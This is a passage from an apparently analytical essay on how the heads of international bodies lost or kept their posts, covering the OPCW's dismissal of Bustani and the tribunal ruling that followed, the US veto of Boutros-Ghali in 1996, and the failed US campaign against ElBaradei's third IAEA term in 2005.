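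The American case would probably have failed this test even after a proper hearing. The judges summarized the charges as poor financial management, a lack of transparency, destruction of staff morale, negligence and betrayal of the members' trust. The American auditors' report of October 2002 supports part of the first charge, but bad budgeting is much less serious than grave misconduct. The OPCW also had no suitable body to hear such a case, because its conference and Executive Council consist of states and its Appeals Council belongs to the secretariat. It would have needed to create one before it could lawfully dismiss a Director-General.

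The judges did not discuss a drawback of this rule. If a Director-General is honest but bad at the job, the members may have to put up with poor leadership until the term ends. At the OPCW that could mean waiting nearly four years. The members could still cut the budget or refuse to adopt the Director-General's proposals, but this would also hurt the organization.

The principle also protects an agency head only until the term ends, so it does not help a head whom the members decline to reappoint.

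The judges did not rule on the American pressure. In their account of the facts, they wrote that the conference had "felt bound" to dismiss Bustani "at the insistent request of the United States", a passage cited in Stanič's (2004) case report, *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*. Having found the dismissal unlawful on other grounds, they did not examine his remaining arguments, including the claim that the conference had misused its authority under a financial threat. The judgment therefore leaves open whether a state may lawfully threaten to withhold its dues in order to remove an agency head.

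### Employee or organ?

The ruling was unusual because courts seldom review the political decisions of international organizations. International lawyers have traditionally judged an organization's actions by whether they serve its functions. Some now prefer a "constitutional" approach, which puts legal limits on what an organization may do even when its members want to do it. Klabbers (2004), in *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT*, asked whether the judgment was "constitutionalism in disguise". He argued that the tribunal took a shortcut by stripping a highly political decision of its political elements and treating what was left as an employment dispute. In his view, the tribunal thereby subjected the conference to the rule of law without saying so. He was most interested in how the tribunal assumed jurisdiction.

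Klabbers's argument helps explain why an employment court ended up with such a case. Under one legal doctrine, an organization may not exceed its powers, but Klabbers called the doctrine "rather impotent" when the members generally accept what the organization has done. Most governments at the special session had backed the dismissal or abstained, so few had any interest in reopening the matter. Bustani could bring a case because he had a contract, a personal loss and a court that could hear him.

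*Casenote*, another commentary on the judgment, stresses the weakness of this route. An agency head is an employee but also has a "constitutional" role in the organization's structure, with their own responsibility for fulfilling its functions. According to this commentary, the tribunal treated Bustani simply as an employee as far as possible and only occasionally considered his wider role.

The distinction matters because people can often lose political offices for political reasons. A parliament can dismiss a prime minister because it has lost confidence in them, and nobody expects the prime minister to sue for breach of contract. If an agency head is more like a prime minister than an employee, loss of confidence alone might be a good enough reason for dismissal, and a court should probably not interfere.

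The comparison is seriously flawed because a prime minister is supposed to carry out the wishes of a majority, whereas the Convention forbids the Director-General to take instructions from any government. The Director-General also sends inspectors into the states that vote on the post. If those states could dismiss a Director-General at will, the Director-General would have a reason to be lenient with the powerful ones.

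The judges treated Bustani as a staff member like any other to establish that they could hear the case, but they relied on the special position of agency heads, and the damage that political dismissals would do to their organizations, to explain why he should win. I see no contradiction, since a person can hold an ordinary employment contract and an unusually sensitive job.

 The reasoning does leave open how much say the members should have over a head who leads badly.

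### What the ruling could not give back

The tribunal set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani the salary and emoluments he would have earned up to 12 May 2005, the last day of his term. The OPCW could subtract his representation allowance and anything it had paid him when he left. The tribunal also awarded him 50,000 euros in moral damages, a twentieth of what he had asked for, and 5,000 euros in costs.

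The ruling came almost 15 months after the vote.

| Date | Event | Days since dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2002 | The conference dismisses Bustani | 0 |
| 19 July 2002 | Bustani files his complaint | 88 |
| 25 July 2002 | The conference appoints Rogelio Pfirter | 94 |
| 29 November 2002 | The OPCW replies to the complaint | 221 |
| 31 March 2003 | The OPCW submits the last written argument | 343 |
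| 15 May 2003 | The judges adopt their ruling | 388 |
| 16 July 2003 | The tribunal delivers it in public | 450 |
| 12 May 2005 | Bustani's term would have ended | 1,116 |

The judges adopted their ruling only about six weeks after the last written argument. Most of the delay came from the exchange of arguments, and nearly three months passed before Bustani filed. The conference appointed his successor six days after he filed, so even a much faster court would have struggled to rule in time. For this reason, some reform proposals would keep an official in post until a court has ruled.

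When the tribunal ruled, Bustani had nearly 22 months left in his term, but Pfirter had already been in the post for about a year and had a four-year term of his own. The OPCW can have only one Director-General, so reinstating Bustani would have meant ending Pfirter's appointment early through no fault of his own, which is very close to what the tribunal had just condemned. The judges did not have to resolve this problem because Bustani did not seek reinstatement.

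The ruling also came too late to affect anything Bustani might have done in the job. If the United States wanted him out because of Iraq, it already had what it wanted, because the invasion began in March 2003, while the two sides in the case were still exchanging written arguments.

Compensation is also a weak deterrent, because the OPCW, which all its members fund, had to pay it, rather than the states that voted for the dismissal. If the money came from the regular budget, the United States would have borne 22% of the cost, and Brazil and the other opponents of the dismissal would have paid their shares too. Even an award of a million euros would have been about a twelfth of the American contribution for 2002. A conference that feared losing that contribution could have found dismissal cheaper even if it had known it would lose in court.

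### How the OPCW responded

The OPCW considered contesting the ruling. A leaked American cable, US Embassy The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2003), describes a meeting on 14 October 2003 at which delegates prepared for that month's conference. Pfirter reported that, according to the OPCW's legal counsel, the organisation could pay, ask the tribunal to review both its jurisdiction and the calculation of damages, or appeal to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court.

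The Dutch ambassador said his government favoured an appeal to the International Court but would go along with the majority, and that ignoring the judgment was unacceptable. He also suggested an informal deal. Bustani was by then Brazil's ambassador in London, so he might accept the moral damages in full and a smaller sum for lost pay. The tribunal had not ordered any deduction for his other earnings, so the OPCW could get one only by persuading him or reopening the case. The American delegate had no instructions from Washington.

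The chairman, Noureddine Djoudi of Algeria, said that most delegations wanted to deal with the matter quickly and that there was a consensus against going back over what Bustani had done. The tribunal had not examined whether the American charges were true either, so no independent body ever settled that question.

Ten days later, according to OPCW's *Report of the Eighth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2003), the conference "noted" the judgment and told the OPCW's lawyers to approach Bustani's about a full and final settlement. If the talks failed, the OPCW reserved the right to ask the tribunal to review the damages. The conference said nothing about challenging the tribunal's jurisdiction or going to the International Court. In practice, the states that had dismissed Bustani let the ruling stand and negotiated over the damages.

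The outcome of those talks is less clear. The conference had asked its chairperson and Pfirter to keep members informed, but OPCW's *Report of the Ninth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2004) does not mention the case. A settlement is the most likely explanation, but the omission does not prove it.

At its 2003 and 2004 sessions, the conference adopted no procedure for dismissing a Director-General and created no independent body to hear charges against one, although the lack of these had caused the trouble. The UNESCO clause naming the tribunal as the court for its Director-General predates the judgment by four years. If anything, the judgment gave other agencies under the tribunal's jurisdiction less reason to copy the clause, since their heads could now argue that they had access to the tribunal without it.

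### The tribunal since then

The OPCW's ordinary staff soon faced the same risk of a ruling that came too late. In October 2003 the agency was starting to enforce a limit on how long employees could stay. According to the American cable, Gordon Vachon, Bustani's former assistant and by then chair of the staff council, told Western diplomats that twelve people whose contracts the OPCW had not extended were taking their cases to the tribunal. He said the OPCW would have replaced them by February, and about 50 more contracts would probably end before the tribunal ruled. If the staff won, it would be too late to take them back, and the OPCW would have to pay them instead, possibly millions of euros in all. Vachon asked whether it would be wiser to suspend the terminations until the judges had decided, as the organization preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty had done. The American ambassador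 replied that some loss of efficiency was normal and temporary.

A recent case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) shows that a dispute can take much longer, and that senior officials below the top may have much less protection. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, who became the WTO's Director-General in March 2021, told the deputies she had inherited that she would not keep them on. Their terms were due to run until the end of September. She offered to pay them through June, but they also wanted termination benefits. Two of them, Yonov Frederick Agah of Nigeria and Karl Brauner of Germany, went to the tribunal after the WTO rejected their appeal. In February 2026 the tribunal ordered the WTO to pay each of them three months' salary, which was all they had asked for.

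The WTO's staff regulations allow the Director-General to terminate an appointment when the needs of the organization make this desirable, as long as the employee receives an indemnity. The dispute was about whether the WTO owed the deputies that indemnity, and the judges did not hold that it had no right to end their contracts early. Kanth's account gives no sign that the judges relied on Bustani's case. They had little need to, because the WTO had a written rule and the OPCW did not.

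The deputies' ruling came almost five years after they received notice, compared with 15 months for Bustani. Part of the difference is that they had to go through an internal appeal first, which the tribunal had allowed him to skip. But the WTO made its final internal decision in January 2022, so the tribunal stage alone took up to four years. An agency head who sued today could not count on a ruling as fast as Bustani's, and even his came too late to matter to those who wanted him removed.

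## How did one vote deny Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term in 1996?

The United States let Boutros-Ghali's five-year term run out and blocked a second with a single vote in the Security Council, so he had no dismissal to challenge in court.

The General Assembly could not reappoint Boutros-Ghali without the Security Council's recommendation, which any of the five permanent members could veto. *Terms of Appointment of the Secretary-General*, a 1946 Assembly resolution, applies the same rules to a renewal as to a first appointment, so a veto can block a sitting Secretary-General as easily as a new candidate. In 1996 two former UN officials proposed a single seven-year term instead, but the United States opposed any change to how the UN chose its head.

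A Secretary-General normally served two terms, but according to the Los Angeles Times (1996), Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian diplomat, promised on his election in 1991 to serve only one. By mid-1995 he was telling governments that he might want a second term, and many of them encouraged him.

### The decision and the leak

Global Policy Forum, an advocacy group that monitored the UN and plainly sympathized with Boutros-Ghali, compiled a day-by-day chronology of the contest. According to the group, the United States had decided to oppose him by early April 1996, after White House discussions that began the previous winter. Boutros-Ghali later said he had learned that Washington decided in late 1995, but the group cautioned against treating his date as definitive.

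Richard Clarke, a White House official in 1996, wrote in his 2004 memoir, *Against All Enemies*, that he had made a secret pact with Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, her spokesman James Rubin, and Michael Sheehan, another official, to oust Boutros-Ghali. They called it Operation Orient Express because they hoped other countries would join in, as the passengers join in the murder in Agatha Christie's novel. President Clinton told them they would never manage it. Clarke may have exaggerated his own role, but he had little reason to invent a plot that makes his side look devious.

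On 13 May Warren Christopher, the US Secretary of State, went to Boutros-Ghali's residence in New York and told him that the United States would veto his re-election. When Boutros-Ghali asked why, Christopher would not tell him, because he did not want to damage their friendship. Boutros-Ghali then asked Christopher, who was a lawyer, to plead his case with Clinton, and Christopher replied that he was the President's lawyer.

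The public learned of the decision five weeks later. Christopher telephoned the *New York Times* with the news on 19 June, on condition of anonymity, and the next day the paper reported that officials called the decision "irrevocable". The *Times* had reached Boutros-Ghali in Bonn for comment, and he responded by announcing that he would run. Other reporters soon identified Christopher as the source. UN diplomats resented the leak, and resented even more that Washington had hardly consulted anyone beforehand.

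The leak also made it harder for the Americans to change their minds. Usborne (1996) argued in the *Independent* report *US votes alone to see off Boutros-Ghali* that since June the administration had feared looking weak if it backed down or compromised.

### Reform, Congress and Bosnia

The official complaint was that Boutros-Ghali had not reformed the UN. The White House wanted a leader who would shrink the bureaucracy and cut costs, and Albright said in September that the UN now needed an administrator rather than a diplomat or statesman.

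His record makes this hard to accept as the whole reason. *UN Head Denied 2nd Term* (Maclean's, 1996) reports that he had cut about 1,000 jobs at the New York headquarters, roughly a tenth of the total, frozen the budget and set up an office of financial oversight. *Boutros-Ghali blames Clinton for keeping the UN weak*, a review of his memoir in the Christian Science Monitor, credits him with the UN's first zero-growth budget. The Americans called these changes too little, too late. Yet on 13 December, in resolution 1091 (1996), the Security Council, with the United States present, commended the reforms he had initiated. The job cuts are better evidence than this praise, since farewell resolutions are usually polite.

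Washington also argued that he had lost the confidence of the Republican-controlled Congress. An American official called him "radioactive" with part of the public. In January 1996 he had talked to a British interviewer about a possible UN tax on airline tickets or currency trading. His spokesmen said he was only describing other people's proposals, but the interview alarmed conservatives who already suspected him of wanting a world government.

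Boutros-Ghali blamed the presidential election. The central claim of his memoir, *Unvanquished*, as summarized in the *New York Times* article *Boutros-Ghali's Book Says* (Lewis, 1999), is that Clinton had to drop him because Bob Dole, the Republican candidate, was accusing the administration of putting American forces under UN control. Dole got laughs by mispronouncing Boutros-Ghali's name. In his convention speech, quoted in ZNetwork's review of the memoir, Dole promised that the armed forces would know that their commander-in-chief was the president and not Boutros-Ghali.

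The election probably explains why Washington acted when it did, but not why Clinton kept to the veto after winning on 5 November. Boutros-Ghali and his aides had expected him to relent. They seem to have overlooked that the Republicans had kept control of Congress, and Clinton still needed Congress to approve any payment to the UN.

Albright came closest to giving Boutros-Ghali a reason at their last dinner, after the Council had chosen his successor. According to his memoir, she told him that he symbolized the UN, which was unpopular in Congress, and that people blamed him for trying to control American military power. She meant the "dual key" in Bosnia, under which NATO could bomb Bosnian Serb forces only if the UN also agreed. This was a wartime arrangement, not a normal power of the Secretary-General, but it is the closest parallel to a compute key in the three cases because he could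 stop a military operation by refusing consent.

Boutros-Ghali protested that it was the UN's commanders on the ground who opposed air strikes, because they feared Serb reprisals against their soldiers. Meisler (1999), in *The Revenge of Boutros Boutros-Ghali*, thought he had brought the trouble on himself by keeping the decision in his own hands. Had he left it to the commander, a French general, the general would probably have made the same choice, and Albright would have had to quarrel with the general instead. Rosemary Righter, who reviewed Boutros-Ghali's memoir for the *Literary Review*, was harsher and considered the damage done by his "fumbling micromanagement" beyond dispute.

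At a critical moment in August 1995, Boutros-Ghali was on a commercial flight and could not be reached, so Albright dealt with Kofi Annan, the Ghanaian official in charge of peacekeeping. Annan instructed the UN's civilian officials and commanders to give up their veto over air strikes for a limited time, according to the memoir of Richard Holbrooke, the chief American negotiator on Bosnia, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *A Peace of Holbrooke*. In a passage reproduced by the website Weapons and Warfare, Holbrooke added that "in a sense Annan won the job on that day". He was writing with hindsight, and Annan had other qualifications. But Holbrooke knew how Washington saw the two men, and on his account Annan, who released the UN's key to air strikes, replaced Boutros-Ghali, who had held on to it.

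Boutros-Ghali took much of the blame in the United States for the deaths of 18 American soldiers in a 1993 raid in Mogadishu, Somalia. Albright's memoir is less favourable to the American side. The Nation's *A Faithful Servant*, a hostile review, points out that she admitted the United States had ignored his advice to disarm the warlords. The United States had also launched an operation without telling the local UN commanders, who then had to rescue its troops.

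When asked in November what had triggered the veto, Boutros-Ghali said he had probably been "too independent". In a speech in London in January 1996, he accused governments of dishonesty for withholding money from the UN and then complaining that it was ineffective, which was widely understood as a criticism of the United States. In April he published an article in the *New York Times* titled "The U.S. Must Pay Its Dues". On other matters he had been accommodating. Inter Press Service reports that some people saw him as America's yes-man, and that he reminded Christopher of the Americans he had given UN jobs at Washington's request. In 1999, Rubin attributed the veto to Boutros-Ghali's failure to manage a Secretary-General's most important relationship, the one with the United States.

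Critics of the veto also pointed to Qana, in southern Lebanon, where Israeli shells hit a UN post on 18 April 1996 and killed many refugees sheltering there. On 7 May Boutros-Ghali released a report that cast strong doubt on Israel's claim that the shelling was an accident, which angered both Israel and the United States. Christopher's visit came six days later. But if Washington had decided by early April, before the shelling, the report could at most have hardened its decision.

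### What Washington offered and threatened

The Americans preferred that he leave quietly, and they first offered to extend his term by a year. When Christopher made the offer, Boutros-Ghali said he could not decide without consulting the President of Egypt. Meisler found this an odd answer from a man who had spent four years proclaiming his independence, and it is hard to reconcile with his oath not to take instructions from any government. He later turned down an emissary, saying "I don't take baksheesh", meaning a tip or a bribe.

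It is unclear when Christopher made the offer. Global Policy Forum's chronology cites several reports that American officials offered the extra year in April. This conflicts with Boutros-Ghali's later statement that the 13 May meeting was the first direct sign that Washington was unhappy with him.

The two sides may have been only a year apart on how long Boutros-Ghali should stay. He wrote that he never meant to serve a full second term and would have accepted two more years, but Meisler found no sign that he told the Americans. By the time French president Jacques Chirac proposed a two-year extension, Washington had already withdrawn its offer of one year.

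On 17 November, two days before the vote, Albright dined with Boutros-Ghali and made a new offer: if he withdrew, he could run a foundation in Geneva and call himself Secretary-General Emeritus. He answered that he was not looking for another job, and privately he found the offer insulting. A White House emissary repeated the offer on 21 November and got the same reply. Other diplomats thought the offer ludicrous, partly because nobody could see where the money would come from.

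The United States put blunter pressure on his supporters. Shortly before African leaders met in Cameroon in July, a US government news agency quoted an unnamed official who warned that Africa would lose the post if it stayed loyal to Boutros-Ghali. By convention, an African could expect to hold the post for another five years, so every African government had something to lose. The leaders endorsed him anyway. Later that month, the US mission threatened action against any UN employee who campaigned for him at the organization's expense. His spokeswoman, Sylvana Foa, compared the unsubstantiated charge that staff were doing so to McCarthyism.

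The threat with the widest reach was financial. The White House argued that Congress would pay what the United States owed the UN only if Boutros-Ghali went, and on the day of the vote the *New York Times* quoted an unnamed official saying so. Usborne put the debt at $1.4 billion, while the UN put it at about $2 billion, some 60% of everything its members owed. The threat was very believable because the United States was already not paying. The White House could also blame Congress and present the threat as a friendly warning, whereas in the dispute over Bustani six years later, OPCW officials accused the US administration itself of threatening to withhold dues.

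### Fourteen votes to one

The Council usually began voting in October, but in 1996 it waited until after the American election. Egypt nominated Boutros-Ghali on 11 November. Ten of the fifteen members then sponsored a resolution to give him a second term: Botswana, Chile, China, Egypt, France, Germany, Guinea-Bissau, Honduras, Indonesia and Russia. Britain, Italy, Poland and South Korea did not sponsor it, which may have given the Americans some hope.

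The Council voted in private on 19 November, with 14 in favour, one against and no abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Nominate Secretary-General for Second Term* (1996). The United States had reportedly asked for a secret ballot. Global Policy Forum presumed that the aim was to let other countries vote no without admitting it, which is plausible, though the General Assembly had recommended secret ballots for this decision in 1946. No other country voted no, not even Britain.

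Boutros-Ghali's supporters discussed ways around the veto, and the obvious one was the General Assembly, where he was popular. It is doubtful that the Assembly could legally have reappointed him over American objections, although *Maclean's* wrote that it technically could, at a risk that this might paralyse or even destroy the UN. Sievers and Daws point out that the Charter uses the same words, "upon the recommendation of the Security Council", for appointing a Secretary-General and for admitting new members. The International Court of Justice has held that the Assembly cannot admit a member without such a recommendation, and there is no obvious reason to read the words differently for a Secretary-General.

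Sievers and Daws also explain why the Assembly could not extend Boutros-Ghali's term as it had extended Trygve Lie's in 1950. The Council's original recommendation of Lie did not specify a term, so the Assembly could claim to be still acting on it. Since 1976 the Council has always specified one. Its recommendation of Boutros-Ghali would have expired with his first term on 31 December, so the Assembly would have had no recommendation left to act on.

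France, China and Russia all supported Boutros-Ghali, and any of them could have vetoed every other candidate. But this could not have given him a second term. It could only have left the UN without a recommended successor when his term ended. Sir John Weston, the British ambassador, warned that nothing would hurt the organization more than uncertainty about who was leading it. Governments that wanted a strong UN had more to fear from an empty post than the United States did, since Congress was already refusing to pay for the organization.

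### How the Council settled on Annan

The United States did not propose a candidate, because other countries would have rejected anyone it named. Albright said she was waiting for a list from Africa. On 25 November Botswana's ambassador told reporters that the African list contained only Boutros-Ghali's name.

This lasted about a week. Italy suggested giving Boutros-Ghali a two-year term and then appointing another African, but on 29 November Albright told the Council that the United States would accept no compromise. The same day Paul Biya, the president of Cameroon and chairman of the Organization of African Unity, wrote to African governments that they must add names to the list of candidates. When the American warning failed in July, they could still hope that Clinton would back down after the election. Now he had used the veto, and the Assembly was due to adjourn on 17 December.

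No African government wanted to be the first to nominate a rival while Boutros-Ghali was still running. On 4 December he announced that he was suspending his candidacy, without formally withdrawing it, because he did not want to appear on a ballot with new names. This let African governments nominate others, and two days later the Council had four candidates.

In the straw polls that followed, each member marked whether it encouraged or discouraged a candidate. Permanent members used red paper to show where a veto was likely. The polls were secret, so the names of the countries that cast red slips come from diplomats and observers. The table gives each candidate's best result while a permanent member was still opposed.

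| Candidate | Votes in favour, of 15 | Permanent members opposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boutros Boutros-Ghali (Egypt) | 14 | United States | Suspended his candidacy |
| Kofi Annan (Ghana) | 14 | France | Recommended on 13 December |
| Amara Essy (Ivory Coast) | 11 | Britain, United States | Withdrew |
| Hamid Algabid (Niger) | 7 | Britain, United States | Withdrew |
| Ahmedou Ould Abdallah (Mauritania) | 7 | Britain, United States | Withdrew |

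France opposed Annan, whom it saw as the American candidate from an English-speaking country, while Britain and the United States opposed all three candidates from French-speaking countries. By 12 December, 14 members supported Annan, including Boutros-Ghali's own country, Egypt, and one permanent member opposed him. Boutros-Ghali had received the same result in November.

France gave way the next day. African diplomats had been pressing Paris to relent because they feared the Council would turn to other regions if the deadlock continued. Albright and her French counterpart were rumoured to have met, but any deal they made has stayed private. France also had little to gain by holding out, because Britain and the United States would not accept its preferred candidates. The Americans had been in a stronger position in November, since they wanted Boutros-Ghali gone more than they wanted any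 particular successor.

The Council then recommended Annan by acclamation, as the United Nations' *Security Council Recommends Kofi Annan of Ghana as Secretary-General* (1996) records. The Assembly appointed him on 17 December for a five-year term beginning 1 January 1997.

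## Why did the United States fail to stop Mohamed ElBaradei's reappointment in 2005?

No state has a veto on the IAEA's Board of Governors, so the United States needed other governments' votes to block a third term for ElBaradei. It spent nine months seeking support, but diplomats told AFP (*ElBaradei Re-Elected By Consensus As UN Nuclear Chief*, 2005) that by the end none of the other 34 members backed it. The Board reappointed him by acclamation on 13 June 2005.

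### Twelve votes out of 35

If all 35 governors voted, ElBaradei needed 24 votes for a two-thirds majority, so the United States could block him with eleven allies. It also had some financial leverage. Pomper (2005), in *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term*, noted that the United States paid about a quarter of the agency's budget, but did not report that it had used the money as a threat.

Allies that wanted to stay out of the dispute could not help the United States much by abstaining, because the Board does not count abstentions. If ten of the 35 governors had abstained, ElBaradei would have needed 17 of the remaining 25 votes, so blocking him would have taken nine votes against, compared with 12 if every governor had voted.

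The contest to succeed ElBaradei showed that a blocking group of twelve was possible. In March 2009 the Board held a yes-or-no ballot on Yukiya Amano of Japan, who got 22 votes with one abstention, according to NucNet's *IAEA invites new candidates for post of director general* (2009). He needed 23. If the other 12 governors all voted, they were exactly enough to stop him. The Board had to ask for new nominations, and Amano won later that year.

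That ballot was secret, as the IAEA's rules require for all elections. Secrecy might have helped the United States in 2005, since a government could have voted against ElBaradei without admitting it. But the Board prefers to choose its Director General by consensus, and a government that wants to prevent a consensus has to object openly.

### Nobody to run against him

In September 2004 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, said that ElBaradei should step aside after two terms. He had raised the matter with ElBaradei in person, according to *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer 2004, *Washington Post*), but ElBaradei had decided to stay if the Board wanted him. That month the Board gave candidates until 31 December to come forward and aimed to choose by June.

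The State Department approached several possible rivals. Its first choice was Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister, who publicly ruled himself out. Two Japanese diplomats, Yukio Takasu and Nobuyasu Abe, also seem to have refused. Washington considered two South Koreans and a Brazilian, Sergio Duarte, but the agency was investigating suspect nuclear work in both countries. By the deadline, ElBaradei was the only candidate.

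A Western diplomat described the difficulty of finding a challenger to Pomper as "a chicken or egg problem". Governments would not promise their votes until someone entered the race, and no one would enter without those promises. A challenger also needed twice as many votes to win as the United States needed to block ElBaradei. A serving foreign minister had little reason to risk losing to a popular incumbent.

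Washington did not strictly need a rival candidate to block ElBaradei. If he had fallen short of two-thirds, the Board would have reopened nominations, and by custom he would have stood aside. The United States had removed Boutros-Ghali this way in 1996, when African governments put forward other names only after the veto. An American policymaker told Linzer that "you can't beat somebody with nobody", but that the administration would try to do so anyway. Its own veto was enough in the Security Council, but in Vienna it had to persuade eleven governments to reject the only candidate while his inspectors were investigating Iran.

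Developing countries on the Board tried to settle the matter early by calling a special meeting for 27 April 2005. The timing suited them because Bolton, one of ElBaradei's main critics, was awaiting Senate confirmation as ambassador to the UN, and his successor at the State Department had not been confirmed either. According to diplomats cited in the Associated Press' *U.N. Mulls New Term for Nuke Agency Head*, the United States was alone in its total opposition but might still win over traditional allies. The Americans objected at the meeting, and the Board put off the decision to avoid a confrontation. Fox News' *IAEA Postpones Vote After U.S. Opposition* reported that the Americans hoped to find the 12 votes before June but still had no candidate.

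### The two-term rule

In December 2004 the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, said the only reason the United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei was an informal agreement among some 14 countries that nobody should head an international organization for more than two terms, Fox News reported. These countries belong to the Geneva Group, made up of the largest contributors to the UN system. Their recommendation does not bind anyone, including the IAEA.

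The principle of term limits predated this dispute. In 1997 the UN General Assembly encouraged the UN's specialized agencies to consider them. In 2009, when ElBaradei was already leaving, the United States joined the European Union and others in asking the IAEA's Board to limit future heads to two terms, according to a leaked American cable, US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/March Board* (2009). Russia, a member of the Geneva Group, opposed the limit. Its governor privately told the Americans that some people in Moscow saw it as a criticism of past Directors General.

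The rule is still a poor explanation for the campaign. ElBaradei's two immediate predecessors had each served at least four terms. *Arrangements for Appointing the Director-General* (1999), a comparison by the UN's food agency, found no term limit at the International Labour Organization, the civil aviation agency or the maritime agency, and the maritime agency's head was in his third term. Powell acknowledged that governments had ignored the rule "more often than not". Takasu, one of the Japanese diplomats Washington hoped would run, told reporters that "we can make an exception", according to AFP's *UN nuclear chief seeking third term as new IAEA board meets* (2004).

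The IAEA never adopted the two-term limit. Governors chuckled in 2009 when Amano promised not to seek a third term, but he began one in 2017. InDepthNews (2019) noted that nearly every other international organization had a two-term limit by then.

A government that was only applying a general rule would also have had no need to search ElBaradei's telephone calls for evidence against him.

### Iraq, Iran and the intercepted calls

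Linzer reported on 12 December 2004, citing three unnamed American officials, that the administration had dozens of intercepted calls between ElBaradei and Iranian diplomats and was searching them for material it could use to oust him. The officials who had read the transcripts said they had found no evidence of serious misconduct. Some in the administration thought the calls showed him helping Iran through a diplomatic crisis, while others saw only normal diplomacy.

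The US government did not confirm the story, so it rests on those anonymous officials, but it is easy to believe. The agency's spokesman said its staff had always assumed somebody was listening. Gary Samore, a former adviser to President Clinton, said he would have been shocked if the United States had not been recording ElBaradei's conversations with the Iranians, according to a wire report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

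The Bush administration's quarrel with ElBaradei began over Iraq. Before the invasion of March 2003, he reported that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and American inspectors reached the same conclusion after the war. He embarrassed the administration again in the last days of the 2004 presidential campaign, when an Iraqi letter to the IAEA became public. The letter reported that more than 340 tons of high explosives, which the agency had monitored before the invasion, had disappeared, and John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, repeatedly used it against President Bush.

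By then Iran was the more pressing disagreement. Iran had hidden nuclear work from the agency for almost two decades. Some Western officials wanted ElBaradei to say that this was non-compliance with Iran's inspection agreement, because if the Board found Iran in non-compliance, it would have to refer the case to the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions. ElBaradei answered that he had reported Iran's cheating and that the next step was a political decision for member states. Anonymous American officials also accused him of hiding damaging details from the Board but offered no evidence.

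In May 2005, Lawrence Wilkerson, Powell's former chief of staff, told staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Bolton had "overstepped his bounds" in trying to prevent the reappointment. He said Bolton had gone out of his way to disparage ElBaradei and had made sure everybody knew that "the maximum power of the United States" would be used against them if ElBaradei returned. *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term* (Pomper, 2005) quotes the interview.

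Wilkerson was not a neutral witness, since he had gone to the Senate to explain why he objected to Bolton's nomination as ambassador, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Democrats May Extend Inquiry on Bolton*. But his account fits what Linzer had reported five months earlier, that Bolton was eager to see ElBaradei go while Powell questioned whether the fight was worth the diplomatic damage. Since Powell had publicly asked ElBaradei to leave, the two men probably disagreed more about methods than about the goal.

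Bolton told the senators that he had opposed a third term because of the two-term policy, according to The Washington Note, a political blog. The Senate inquiry did little to test this explanation. One charge was that he had withheld information from his superiors about the lack of foreign support for his campaign. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Nomination of John R. Bolton to Be U.S. Representative* (2005) called this charge unsubstantiated but acknowledged that nobody had investigated it.

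### Why the allies would not help

The press report about the intercepts made it harder for the United States to block ElBaradei's reappointment. A European diplomat told reporters that it "only reinforces ElBaradei". Samore thought it would make countries less willing to join an American challenge, and he doubted that Washington could find 12 votes.

Even Britain seemed reluctant to join what it saw as revenge for Iraq, according to Linzer. Britain, France and Germany also had a practical reason to keep ElBaradei, because they relied on his inspectors to check that Iran had suspended uranium enrichment during its negotiations with them. France and Germany openly supported him, as did China and the developing countries, which were pleased to have one of their own in the post for the first time.

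The Americans had also weakened their own case. In September 2004 a Western official familiar with their position told AFP that the United States thought ElBaradei had "done a very good job". The praise was consistent with the two-term argument, but it gave other governments no reason to vote against him. One diplomat in Vienna still doubted that ElBaradei would keep his post, citing Bustani's removal. Samore disagreed, because people generally saw Bustani as a poor manager, whereas ElBaradei was doing well and had been right about Iraq.

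John Wolf, the State Department's senior official for nonproliferation until June 2004, thought such campaigns damaged American interests more widely. He told Linzer that when other governments saw the campaigns as spiteful, the atmosphere became so sour that Washington could not win support even for its legitimate concerns.

### Did he pay for American support?

European officials asked Condoleezza Rice, Powell's successor, to resolve the matter when she visited London in early June 2005, and she invited ElBaradei to Washington. On 8 June, the *Washington Post* reported that the administration had decided to drop its opposition but wanted him to change his stance on Iran. Rice and ElBaradei talked for about half an hour the next day, partly alone. Her spokesman, Sean McCormack, then told reporters that the United States still believed in the two-term rule but would "join the consensus",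 according to *State Dept. Daily Press Briefing June 9, 2005* (2005).

The Board met four days later. Japan objected for about six hours to having the appointment as the first item on the agenda. When it dropped the objection, the Board agreed almost immediately. The General Conference approved the appointment on 26 September, for a term ending on 30 November 2009.

A Western diplomat told Reuters, in a story that Dawn carried, that Washington was backing ElBaradei "in exchange for what it hopes will be a tougher stance on Iran". Diplomats at the IAEA denied that he had made a deal, and ElBaradei said that he and Rice had not discussed his election. That may be true, but it does not rule out an understanding reached in other conversations. When a reporter asked whether Rice had told ElBaradei about the change of policy, McCormack said only that ElBaradei had had several conversations in Washington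 and understood the American position. The Western diplomat, however, spoke only of American hopes and did not claim that ElBaradei had promised anything.

ElBaradei's public position on Iran hardly changed. In January he said that Iran had clearly cheated in the past but was now cooperating, and that its work on material for a bomb had stopped (Weymouth 2005, *Washington Post interview with ElBaradei*). At his press conference on 13 June, he said that Iran had opened its sites and kept its promise to suspend the work, but still owed information about its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium (IAEA transcript). His deputy, Pierre Goldschmidt, was about to give the Board a report that a European diplomat called tough, but it concerned an investigation that had already lasted two years.

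ElBaradei also does not appear to have used his most valuable vacancy to please Washington. The dispute had delayed his choice of a successor to Goldschmidt, who ran inspections. The reported candidates included officials from Canada and Australia, both close American allies. ElBaradei gave the post to Olli Heinonen, who already ran the agency's inspections in the Middle East.

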